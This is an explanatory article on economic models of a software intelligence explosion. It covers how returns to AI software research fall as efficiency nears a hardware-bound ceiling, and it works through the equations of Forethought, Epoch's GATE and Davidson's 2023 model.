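# How returns to AI software research decline as efficiency nears its ceiling

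## What is the feedback parameter, and why must it fall near a ceiling?

AI progress comes from more computing hardware and better software to run on it. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning methods and the tools built around a model. Software efficiency (S) is the amount of AI capability or AI labour that a fixed amount of hardware yields. Researchers measure its growth in doublings or in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

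AI systems already do a growing part of the research that raises S. If they come to do all of it, better software will supply more research labour, which will improve the software further without any new chips. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates this software feedback loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips or robots build more chip factories. Training a new model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, so the software loop can run fastest, and modellers usually study it with hardware held fixed. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop alone makes AI progress accelerate.

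Whether progress accelerates depends on the feedback parameter, r, which measures the returns to software research. If r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, each improvement arrives faster than the last. This can't continue forever, because a fixed stock of chips can only do so much, however good its software is. So r has to fall, and the way it falls determines how far software improves before the acceleration stops.

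### A toy version of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the tension inside the loop with a small example. It begins when ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), their name for AI that can fully automate AI research, arrives. At first, the available hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Because the easy ideas are gone, the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers finish in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce but triples the number of papers needed for the next, so doublings take longer and longer and progress fizzles out.

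Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four finish the third in a little over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows, so progress accelerates. Progress would neither speed up nor slow down if each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

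### The law of motion

The equation behind most of these models comes from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. It ties the growth rate of S to the research labour at work, L, and to the level that S has already reached:

growth rate of S = constant × L^p × S^(−β)

The exponent p is the labour elasticity, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour instantly doubles. It is normally below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share limited computing power for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) puts p at about 0.3. That is the product of 0.6 for duplication and 0.5 for the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments. Doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the pace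 of progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

The difficulty exponent β measures how steeply improvements get harder to find as software gets better. At Forethought's central value of 0.25, a workforce of constant size makes progress at 84% of its previous pace after each doubling of S.

While humans do the research, L is a number of people and grows as companies hire. Full automation changes this. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L becomes proportional to S. Putting S in the place of L gives

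growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − β)

and everything now turns on whether p is larger than β. The ratio r = p/β expresses the same comparison. With r above 1 the growth rate rises as software improves, with r equal to 1 software grows at a steady exponential rate, and with r below 1 growth slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the same threshold. They add that r above 1 accelerates progress only for as long as the condition holds.

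We can also define r without AI labour, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The two definitions agree because, if a human workforce grows at a steady rate, software can also grow at a steady rate only when S^β rises as fast as L^p, and then S grows p/β times as fast as L. Modellers can therefore estimate r from the historical record, before AI does the research. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 in the version that fizzles and about 1.7 in the one that accelerates.

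### What r does to doubling times

The equation implies that each doubling of S takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes 100 days, the doubling times are as follows.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 90 days | 100 days | 123 days |
| Third | 81 days | 100 days | 152 days |
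| Fourth | 73 days | 100 days | 187 days |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 345 days | 400 days | 561 days |

The steps from row to row are modest because p is small. The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, and p scales how sharply they do so. Eth and Davidson give an example that leaves out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting p at 1. When r is 3, each doubling in their example takes 63% as long as the previous one, so a first doubling of a month is followed by doublings of 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If p were 0.3, the same r would shorten each doubling only to 87% of the previous one. Two forecasts with the same r can therefore predict very different speeds if they use different values of p.

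### Infinity in finite time

If the r = 2 column is continued, each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, about 1,013 days. Software improves roughly a hundredfold by day 500, by 6.4 OOMs by day 900 and by 12.7 OOMs by day 1,000, and it passes every finite level before day 1,013. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The accelerating toy example reaches one after eight months. Any constant r above 1 produces one, though it comes later when r is barely above 1.

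Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality some time before the critical date, much as exponential growth stops describing a population once overcrowding sets in. Ord does not count this against the equation. If software plateaus many OOMs above its starting point, an accelerating curve may describe most of the climb well and fail only near the top. (Readers who compare papers should know that Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + p − β. Its threshold for acceleration is also 1, but its values are not comparable with p/β.)

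On fixed hardware, the feedback parameter must eventually fall, though people may disagree about when. A given stock of chips has finite memory, so it can hold only a finite number of distinct programs, and one of them must be the best. Forethought gives the example that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert.

### The ceiling, the headroom and the turning point

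The ceiling is the highest software efficiency that anyone can reach on the given hardware. It may be lower than the absolute physical limit, and Ord lists several reasons progress might saturate sooner, including the best that neural networks can do as a type of algorithm, the information missing from the available training data, and limitations inherent in the AI that starts the process. Headroom, written D, is the distance in OOMs from the starting software efficiency to the ceiling. A headroom of 10 means that the best possible software is ten billion times as efficient as the starting software.

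r is the number of software doublings that each doubling of research input produces. At the ceiling, software can't double again, so r must be zero. Eth and Davidson accept this, although they spend most of their report arguing that r may well be above 1 when ASARA arrives. They call its current value "presumably unsustainable in the long run" and leave open how quickly it falls as software approaches the limit.

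They do argue that the first ASARA systems will probably not be close to the limit. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they are the cleverest possible. ASARA will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation for its training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of waste to remove. Both are good reasons to expect some headroom, but only the second gives any hint of how much, and only up to human efficiency.

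If r starts above 1 and ends at 0, it must either pass through 1 or jump past it. The software level at which this happens is the turning point, where acceleration ends. The argument from finite hardware shows that a turning point exists at or below the ceiling, but not where it is. With 10 OOMs of headroom, it could come after one OOM or after 9.9. In Forethought's model, r declines linearly with the number of OOMs gained, an assumption that does not follow from the existence of a ceiling. The projection by Chan and colleagues that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half is explicitly conditional on r staying at its historical level and on no other bottleneck appearing.

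The growth rate peaks at the turning point, but software keeps improving afterwards. Each doubling takes longer than the last, though the doublings can stay fast for a long while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is below 1 from the start, at 0.7, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in this case, software efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare, very roughly, with the yearly improvement of frontier AI from software and hardware together. A system that accelerated for a long time before its turning point would start slowing from a much higher speed.

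### What an order of magnitude counts

"Ten OOMs of headroom" can refer to at least three quantities, which have different limits. Better software might reach the same capability with less training compute, reach more capability with the same training compute, or run more AI workers in parallel on the same chips.

An extreme case shows how the first two senses differ. Suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). In the first sense, an improvement of 16 OOMs would mean training an equally good system with 10^12 FLOP, about what a phone's chip can do in a second. That is very hard to believe. In the second sense, it would mean that 10^28 FLOP produce what today's methods would need 10^44 FLOP to match. That claim is also bold, but it is harder to dismiss. Forethought states its headroom in this second sense.

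The feedback loop, however, depends on the third quantity, because L in the law of motion is a supply of labour. Forethought therefore says that software has doubled when the same compute runs twice as many parallel copies, or when some other improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. Forethought offers two ways to convert training efficiency into this measure. If one counts only the compute needed to run a model, scaling results imply that a fourfold gain in training efficiency gives two to four times as many copies, so ten OOMs of training efficiency would be 5 to 10 OOMs of extra workers. More efficient training also produces smarter workers, and when this is included, Forethought roughly estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of the workforce. Ten OOMs would then become 20 if that rate held all the way up, which nobody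 knows.

The choice of scale also affects r. If one doubling on the first scale equals two on the second, then r and the headroom are both twice as large on the second, and Forethought doubles its estimate of r for this reason. The date of the turning point is the same on either scale, and only the number of OOMs at which it occurs changes. Combining r from one scale with headroom from the other leads to errors. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units, so data cannot determine β by itself, only ratios in which the units cancel.

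Tadepalli also rejects the idea that enough copies can always replace a cleverer worker. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model has two returns parameters, one for efficiency on tasks that AI can already do and one for the spread of AI to new tasks, and progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1. Ord similarly objects that a model in which S stands for efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" but does not model the growth of intelligence itself. He thinks such a model may still give a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli argues that the simple equation can instead overestimate progress, because it leaves out the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If Tadepalli is right,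 using a single r and a single headroom might hide the real bottleneck.

The most developed estimate of headroom is Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs, which is best treated as an input to the models, not a finding. The first 2 to 6 OOMs would make AI training as efficient as human learning. A human lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 FLOP, against an assumed 10^28 for ASARA, and the range allows for doubt about both figures. The other 4 to 10 OOMs would take training beyond human efficiency. To estimate them, Forethought lists ways the brain falls short of the best possible learner and guesses a factor for each. The largest factor, 10 to 100,000, reflects how little data a person takes in relative to the number of connections in the brain. Others cover the share of a life spent on irrelevant material, the quality of teaching, and the physical constraints on brain tissue. The product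 of these guesses is 4 to 14 OOMs, but Forethought cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice.

The room for efficiency gains depends as much on the starting point as on the ceiling. An earlier estimate by Davidson and colleagues was about 12 OOMs, 5 below the efficiency of human learning and 7 above it, partly because they assumed the first system would be trained with 10^29 FLOP. Starting with ten times as much training compute adds one OOM to the gap, but AI systems that only partly automate research will use up some of it before full automation arrives. There is little historical evidence to check these totals against. The largest gain in training efficiency that Forethought could cite was about 2 OOMs in three years, for models that match GPT-2, while even the low end of its range for the total gain is about 6 OOMs.

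## How far does acceleration go if returns fall in a straight line?

A forecast needs a rule for how r changes between the starting point and the ceiling. Forethought uses the simplest one, the falling-returns form, in which r falls in a straight line as the logarithm of software efficiency rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. This gives a short formula for the number of OOMs over which progress accelerates, and a longer one for its top speed.

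### The model in four lines

The simulation begins on the day ASARA arrives, with hardware held fixed. It moves forward one doubling of software at a time and repeats four steps:

```
software      = 2 × software
time          = time + doubling time
doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
r             = r − r0/N
```

The first two lines keep count. Software has doubled, and the clock moves on by however long the doubling took.

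The third line is the doubling-time rule from the law of motion, which shortens the next doubling only while r is above 1.

The fourth line lowers r by r0/N at each doubling, so r reaches zero after N doublings. Here r0 is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the starting software and the ceiling. If r0 is 2.4 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, for instance, r falls by 0.06 per doubling. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, and so does the time the next doubling takes.

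The labour elasticity p stays constant, so as r = p/β falls, the difficulty exponent β rises. On a logarithmic scale, β is twice its starting value when software is halfway to the ceiling and ten times that value when it is 90% of the way. Forethought describes the same change in terms of output, with each doubling of cumulative research input yielding half as many software doublings at the halfway point as at the start.

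The model's only inputs are p, r0, N and the length of the first doubling. When a reader objected online that the model seemed far too detailed given how poorly its inputs were known, Forethought's Tom Davidson replied that it was "Literally four lines of code" and that the paper was long because estimating the inputs was hard. He conceded that the headroom estimate's allowance for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm was "especially ungrounded". The formulas below show how much an error in the headroom estimate matters.

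### The length of the first doubling

Forethought assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months. It starts from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Improvements made after the main training run shorten this to about six months, and Forethought then halves that to convert training efficiency into labour.

Forethought assumes that ASARA replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, which increases labour 900-fold. The law of motion implies that software progress would then be about 15 times as fast. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. The extra copies contribute less, 30^0.3 or about 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

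Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11.4 days.

### Where acceleration ends

Let x be the share of the distance to the ceiling that software has covered, counted in OOMs. If the headroom is 11 OOMs and software has gained 5.5, x is one half. A straight-line decline means that

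r = r0 × (1 − x)

Acceleration ends when r equals 1, which happens at x = 1 − 1/r0. Multiplying this share by the headroom D gives the distance in OOMs:

OOMs of acceleration = D × (1 − 1/r0)

If r0 is 2, acceleration lasts for exactly half of the headroom. If r0 is 1 or less, it never begins. The table uses the bottom, middle and top of Forethought's headroom range. Its figures, and the others below that apply the formulas, were calculated for this reference and are not Forethought's published results.

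| Starting returns (r0) | Share of headroom | D = 6 | D = 11 | D = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.5 OOMs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Forethought's median for r0 is 1.2. At that value, with 11 OOMs of headroom, progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs, about a 70-fold improvement, and then slows for the remaining 9.2. Forethought's upper bound for r0 is 3.6, and it treats 2.5, close to the 2.4 in the table, as roughly typical of the cases in which progress accelerates.

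The result is most sensitive to r0 when r0 is close to 1. In the D = 11 column, raising r0 from 1.2 to 1.3 adds 0.7 OOMs of acceleration, while raising it from 3.5 to 3.6 adds less than 0.1. This matters for the contrast Forethought draws between its forecast and the view of Erdil and Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM. With a straight-line decline and 11 OOMs of headroom, they would be right if r0 were below 1.1. It is hard to tell an r0 of 1.1 from an r0 of 1.3 with the available evidence, but an r0 of 1.3 gives two and a half times as many OOMs of acceleration.

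Errors in the headroom estimate matter less when r0 is low. At r0 = 1.2, each extra OOM of headroom extends the acceleration by a sixth of an OOM. Even if the ceiling were 30 OOMs away, almost three times as far as the benchmark assumes, acceleration would stop after 5 OOMs. At r0 = 3.6, each extra OOM of headroom extends it by 0.72 OOMs. The objection that headroom estimates are ungrounded is therefore strongest when returns start high, which is also when the forecasts are most dramatic.

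The formula does not include p or the length of the first doubling. The value of p affects only how sharply doubling times change, and the length of the first doubling scales all the later ones equally. If ASARA arrived with twice the initial speed-up, software would reach the turning point at the same level of efficiency but in half the time.

The formula holds r0 fixed, but r0 is itself p divided by β, so p would matter a great deal if we knew β and were unsure about p. With β at 0.25, doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise r0 from 1.2 to 2.4 and the acceleration from 1.8 OOMs to 6.4. Forethought treats r and p as separate inputs because the historical record is direct evidence about r. A higher p then implies a higher β, and the turning point does not move.

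The same reasoning applies to some kinds of outside help. Another reader asked Davidson why the model leaves out growth in computing hardware, which would probably continue during the explosion. Davidson answered that more hardware would speed up progress, perhaps fitting ten years of it into six months instead of twelve, but would make less difference to how long the explosion lasts. He suggested imitating a doubling of hardware by doubling the initial speed, which in the model makes progress take less time but doesn't change the turning point.

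### One run from start to ceiling

If r0 = 2.4, p = 0.3, the first doubling takes 11.4 days and the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, there are 36.5 doublings left, and r falls by 0.066 with each one to reach zero at the ceiling. The first doubling multiplies the doubling time by 2^(0.3 × (1/2.4 − 1)), which is 0.886, so the second takes 10.1 days. By then r is 2.33, the multiplier is 0.888, and the third doubling takes 9.0 days. Each later doubling time is calculated the same way.

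| Doublings so far | OOMs gained | Day | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 11.4 days |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46 | 2.07 | 6.4 days |
| 10 | 3.0 | 72 | 1.74 | 3.9 days |
| 15 | 4.5 | 88 | 1.41 | 2.6 days |
| 20 | 6.0 | 100 | 1.09 | 2.1 days |
| 22 | 6.6 | 104 | 0.96 | 2.0 days |
| 25 | 7.5 | 110 | 0.76 | 2.2 days |
| 30 | 9.0 | 124 | 0.43 | 4.3 days |
| 33 | 9.9 | 142 | 0.23 | 13 days |
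| 35 | 10.5 | 181 | 0.10 | 74 days |

If r had stayed at 2.4, software would have become infinitely efficient on about day 100. With the straight-line decline, software on that day is a million times as efficient as it was at the start, and r is still slightly above 1.

The turning point comes about two days later, but it would be hard to notice because doublings take close to two days both before and after it. In the 20 days after day 104, software improves by another factor of 256, more than it gained in the first 45 days. The slowdown becomes severe only in roughly the last order of magnitude. The thirty-sixth doubling takes two and a half months, and the ceiling is then too close for a full thirty-seventh.

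If the same run starts at r0 = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks from 11.4 days to 10.0 over the first seven doublings and then starts to grow again. By day 104 software has gained 3 OOMs, compared with 6.6 in the first run. It reaches 6 OOMs on day 245, when each doubling takes 24 days. In this case the explosion is fast almost entirely because of the initial speed-up from ASARA, and the acceleration adds little.

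### The peak speed

Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). In an example from Forethought, with r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, the pace doubles about once every five doublings of software. That rate applies at the start of a run, before r has fallen far. In the run above, the pace doubles after six software doublings and again after nearly eight more, but never a third time.

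To get the pace at any point, we add up these small gains in logarithms. With r falling in a straight line, the sum is

ln(pace ÷ starting pace) = p × D × ln 10 × (x + ln(1 − x)/r0)

The x inside the brackets represents the speedup from a growing AI workforce. The second term represents the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find, and it is always negative because 1 − x is less than 1. The speedup grows faster at first, but the slowdown later dominates and grows without limit as x approaches 1.

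The pace is highest at the turning point, so we can put x = 1 − 1/r0 into the equation:

ln(peak speed-up) = p × D × ln 10 × (1 − 1/r0 − ln(r0)/r0)

In the benchmark case, p = 0.3 and D = 11, so the part before the bracket is 7.6. The bracket is 0.015 at r0 = 1.2, 0.219 at 2.4 and 0.366 at 3.6, which gives peak paces of 1.1, 5 and 16 times the starting pace. Running the four lines of the model step by step gives 1.1, 5.6 and 17 times. The stepwise figures are slightly higher because that method holds r constant during each doubling, while the formula lowers it continuously.

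The speed-up is measured from a starting pace that ASARA has already raised. If ASARA makes software progress 8 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, progress peaks at about 9 times the 2020–2024 pace when r0 = 1.2, about 40 times when r0 = 2.4 and about 130 times when r0 = 3.6.

Unlike the turning point, the peak depends heavily on p. Halving p reduces the peak speed-up to its square root, and doubling p squares it. At r0 = 2.4, increasing p from 0.15 to 0.6, the two ends of Forethought's range, raises the peak from 2.3 to 28 times the starting pace. This makes the peak hard to estimate, because p depends on two numbers, and Forethought knows of no good evidence for one of them, the penalty for duplicated effort. The headroom affects the peak in the same way as p. An extra OOM or two lengthens the acceleration modestly but raises the top speed much more.

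By the same equation, the pace falls back to its starting level when x + ln(1 − x)/r0 returns to zero, which again depends only on r0. At r0 = 1.2 this happens once software has covered 31% of the headroom, or 3.5 of 11 OOMs. At 2.4 the figure is 88% (9.7 OOMs), and at 3.6 it is 97% (10.7 OOMs). Davidson remarked in the online discussion that things slow down fairly quickly once r is below 1. That fits the median case, in which the pace has fallen to about half its starting level midway to the ceiling. It fits less well when r0 is 2.4, where software gains more than 3 OOMs after the turning point before the pace returns to its starting level.

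Epidemiologists use the same mathematics. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where each early case infects r0 other people, the number of current cases peaks when a share 1 − 1/r0 of the population, called the herd-immunity threshold, has caught the disease. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the epidemic continues, reaching 88% of the population if r0 is 2.4. Remaining headroom corresponds to the people who can still be infected, and the logarithm of the pace rises and falls with x in the same way as the number of current cases. The similarity is only in the equations, but it explains why progress continues so far past the turning point, since a good deal of headroom is left when the pace peaks.

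### From orders of magnitude to doublings

The benchmark converts 11 OOMs of headroom directly into 36.5 doublings of software. Forethought instead starts by expressing headroom in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting one OOM of effective training compute as one year. Effective compute combines hardware and software, so doubling either one doubles it. In a note, Forethought then converts years into doublings by assuming four doublings of effective compute a year.

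Four doublings a year multiply effective compute by 16, not 10, so the median headroom of 11 years is 44 doublings rather than 36.5. The model's four lines, however, count doublings of labour. Forethought estimates two of these for each doubling of training efficiency, so 44 doublings of effective compute would be 88 doublings of software on that measure.

The note does not mention this second step, but Forethought's results make sense only if the simulation includes something like it. Some simulated runs fit ten or more years of overall AI progress into one year. Forethought counts ten years of overall progress as twenty years of software progress, which is 80 doublings at one every three months. At the same rate, the largest headroom in its range, 16 years, would allow only 64 doublings.

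The assumed number of doublings does not affect the share of the headroom over which progress accelerates, but it does affect the peak speed, because it multiplies the whole exponent.

| Starting returns (r0) | Share of headroom covered by acceleration | Peak speed-up with 36.5 doublings | With 44 | With 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 5 | 7 | 55 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 16 | 29 | 820 |

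In the last column, the peak at r0 = 3.6 is hundreds of times the starting pace, which already includes ASARA's eightfold speedup. The model is probably not meaningful at such speeds. Doublings would occur every twenty minutes, far faster than anyone can train a new AI system, and the basic version of the model leaves out training time. The figures in the 36.5 column are the most conservative of the three. Peak speeds can be compared fairly between models only if both count the same number of doublings.

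### How well founded is the straight line?

Only the end of the line, where r reaches zero, is firmly justified. The equal steps before it are just the simplest way to get from a positive starting value to zero.

Forethought starts the line at a median r0 of 1.2, which it gets by taking an estimate of 1.7 for today's software and subtracting 0.17 for each of the 3 OOMs it expects before ASARA. That slope puts the ceiling 10 OOMs above today's software and only 7 above ASARA's. If r kept falling at this rate, it would reach 1 just 1.1 OOMs after ASARA.

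The simulation instead draws a new, flatter line that starts at 1.2 and runs for 11 OOMs, which gives the benchmark's 1.8 OOMs of acceleration. If we keep the 11 OOMs above ASARA but draw a single line from today, the line is 14 OOMs long, r is about 1.3 when ASARA arrives, and acceleration lasts for 2.8 OOMs. This inconsistency is small compared with the uncertainty about r0, but it changes the median case by 1 OOM of acceleration even though the shape of the decline is the same.

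Forethought warns that its straight-line assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall steeply while software is still far from the ceiling, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements require experiments too large for a fixed stock of chips. Alternatively, r might stay near its starting value until software is within an OOM of the ceiling. With r0 at 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, progress would then accelerate for at least 10 OOMs, compared with 6.4 if returns fell in a straight line.

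## What changes if the ceiling slows growth directly instead of lowering returns?

A modeller can also leave r unchanged and have the ceiling slow growth directly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, did this in March 2025 with GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch and Forethought describe the effect in similar terms, as returns to research that shrink to zero near the limit, and in both models a quantity falls linearly with the logarithm of software efficiency. That quantity is r in Forethought's model and a multiplier on the pace of progress in GATE. This growth-penalty form moves the turning point and can prevent a loop from accelerating at all, even when r0 is above 1.

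### How GATE slows progress near a limit

GATE covers the whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), a social planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who wants the highest possible consumption over time, divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on chips and software. More chips and better software let AI take over more tasks. That raises output, which leaves the planner more to invest. Software efficiency follows this equation:

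growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log Smax − log S) / (log Smax − log S0)

The first three terms are the law of motion in different notation. I is yearly spending on software research, λ corresponds to the labour elasticity p, and φ corresponds to the difficulty exponent β. Epoch sets the constant θ so that software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year. Smax is the ceiling, and S0 is the efficiency at the start of 2025, when the simulation begins.

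The last term, the growth penalty, is the share of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling still remaining. It starts at 1, is one half when software has gained half of the available OOMs, and reaches 0 at the ceiling. The ratio λ/φ, Epoch's measure of returns to software research, stays at its default of 1.25 throughout.

Epoch's default for λ is only 0.14, so offsetting the penalty takes a large increase in spending. Suppose the ceiling is 4 OOMs up and software has gained 2. Without the penalty, the planner would need to spend about 40 times as much as at the start to keep software growing at its original rate. The penalty halves the growth rate, and offsetting that multiplies the required spending by another 2^(1/0.14), or about 141. In total, spending would have to rise about 5,600-fold.

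Chips follow the same law, but with returns of 5.2 and a ceiling of 10^23 operations a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. Epoch calculates this ceiling by multiplying the best energy efficiency that today's type of chip could reach by the energy a dollar might buy, then spreading the hardware cost over ten years.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who sent Epoch comments on the paper, found it unclear how GATE handles the fall in software returns near the limits. He counted this among the most important questions in the field. The equation partly resolves his complaint, but *GATE* defends the penalty mainly as a flexible way for users to try out different beliefs about limits. Its argument that limits exist is sound. For many standard algorithms, for example, running time already grows as slowly with problem size as theory allows. But the argument would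 support any rule that brings growth to zero at the ceiling.

### Where Epoch puts the software ceiling

By default, software in GATE can become up to 10,000 times as efficient as it was at the start of 2025, a gain of 4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this number "highly speculative" and considers anything from 2 to 12 orders of magnitude plausible. It offers three rough arguments for its estimate.

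One estimate starts from a theorem about how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly. Epoch applies it to ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and finds that about 10^11 operations might be enough to train an image classifier. A leading classifier took 4 × 10^21, which would leave room for about 10 OOMs of improvement. But Epoch uses ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the number of data points, as if one photograph per category were enough. With the training set's roughly 1.3 million photographs, the same formula gives between 4 and 5 OOMs.

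Another argument comes from Davidson's 2023 model, in which training AI that can do every cognitive task might take 10^36 operations with 2020 methods. That is 12 orders of magnitude more than a person's brain performs in its first 30 years. Epoch uses that gap as the top of its range, although it accepts that software might eventually become more efficient than the brain.

The default is based on a trend. Algorithms for language and vision have improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or roughly 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch thinks they will more likely than not improve by another 4. Taken literally, that forecast puts the median ceiling more than 4 OOMs above current efficiency.

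Epoch's 4 OOMs is low compared with the 12 or more in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* or the 6 to 16 in Forethought's simulation. The actual gap is wider, because Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs start when ASARA arrives, while Epoch's 4 must also cover all software progress between 2025 and then.

### Davidson's earlier model

Epoch took several of its inputs from the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. The model divides production into goods and services, hardware research and software research, and AI gradually takes over the work in all three. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about 5 doublings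 of computing power per dollar. Epoch's defaults are almost the same, although its explanation of the software figure also cites a range from Davidson with a geometric mean of 2.

These ratios describe returns at the start, so they don't show whether the 2023 model lowers the exponent or the growth rate as it nears its ceilings. Either rule could begin from a ratio of 1.25. In 2023 Davidson was mainly interested in the period before full automation, and Forethought presents its 2025 model as the more careful treatment of software progress afterwards.

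### A software-only loop with GATE's penalty

GATE does not contain the loop that Forethought simulates. Its planner decides how much to spend on research, and spending depends on the whole economy. Epoch also warns that GATE will probably predict poorly near and after full automation, which is when a software loop would run. Comparing the two rules therefore requires adapting GATE, and the results below are not Epoch's.

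The adaptation fixes the stock of chips and lets AI do all the research, so that research labour is proportional to S, as in the basic loop. It keeps GATE's penalty but uses p and β in place of λ and φ. With x as the share of the headroom that software has covered,

growth rate of S = constant × S^e × (1 − x)

where e = p − β, which is the same as p(1 − 1/r0). Each OOM of software multiplies the pace by 10^e through the larger AI workforce, after allowing for harder problems. The same OOM also brings the ceiling closer, which lowers the pace.

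In the benchmark case, p is 0.3 and the headroom D is 11 OOMs. At r0 = 1.2, e is 0.05, so each OOM raises the pace by 12% before the penalty. The first OOM shrinks the remaining distance by 9%, from 11 to 10, so the pace rises by only 2% overall. The second shrinks it by 10%, from 10 to 9, and the pace rises by 1%. The third shrinks it by 11%, from 9 to 8, and the pace falls slightly. The pace therefore peaks early in the third OOM.

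For the exact position, we set the two effects equal. The workforce adds e × ln 10 per OOM to the logarithm of the pace, and the penalty subtracts 1 divided by the number of OOMs left. Acceleration ends when the software is 1/(e × ln 10) OOMs below the ceiling, so

OOMs of acceleration = D − 1/(e × ln 10)

| Starting returns (r0) | Gain in pace per OOM, before the penalty | Acceleration ends this far below the ceiling | OOMs of acceleration, growth-penalty form | OOMs of acceleration, falling-returns form |
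|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6% | 15.9 OOMs (below the starting point) | none | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 8.7 OOMs | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2.4 | 50% | 2.5 OOMs | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 3.6 | 65% | 2.0 OOMs | 9.0 | 7.9 |

At r0 = 1.1, the first OOM adds 6% and the penalty takes away 9%, so progress slows from the start. Progress speeds up at first only if r0 is above about 1.15. With 6 OOMs of headroom, the threshold would be about 1.32, because each OOM uses up a larger share of the distance to the ceiling.

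Headroom also matters more in the growth-penalty form than in the falling-returns form. The turning point sits a fixed number of OOMs below the ceiling, so every extra OOM of headroom adds a full OOM of acceleration. At r0 = 1.2, 16 OOMs of headroom would give 7.3 OOMs of acceleration, and 6 would give none. In the falling-returns form, the same headrooms would give 2.7 and 1.0. Doubts about estimates of the ceiling therefore undermine the growth-penalty form most when returns are modest, as they are at Forethought's median r0 of 1.2.

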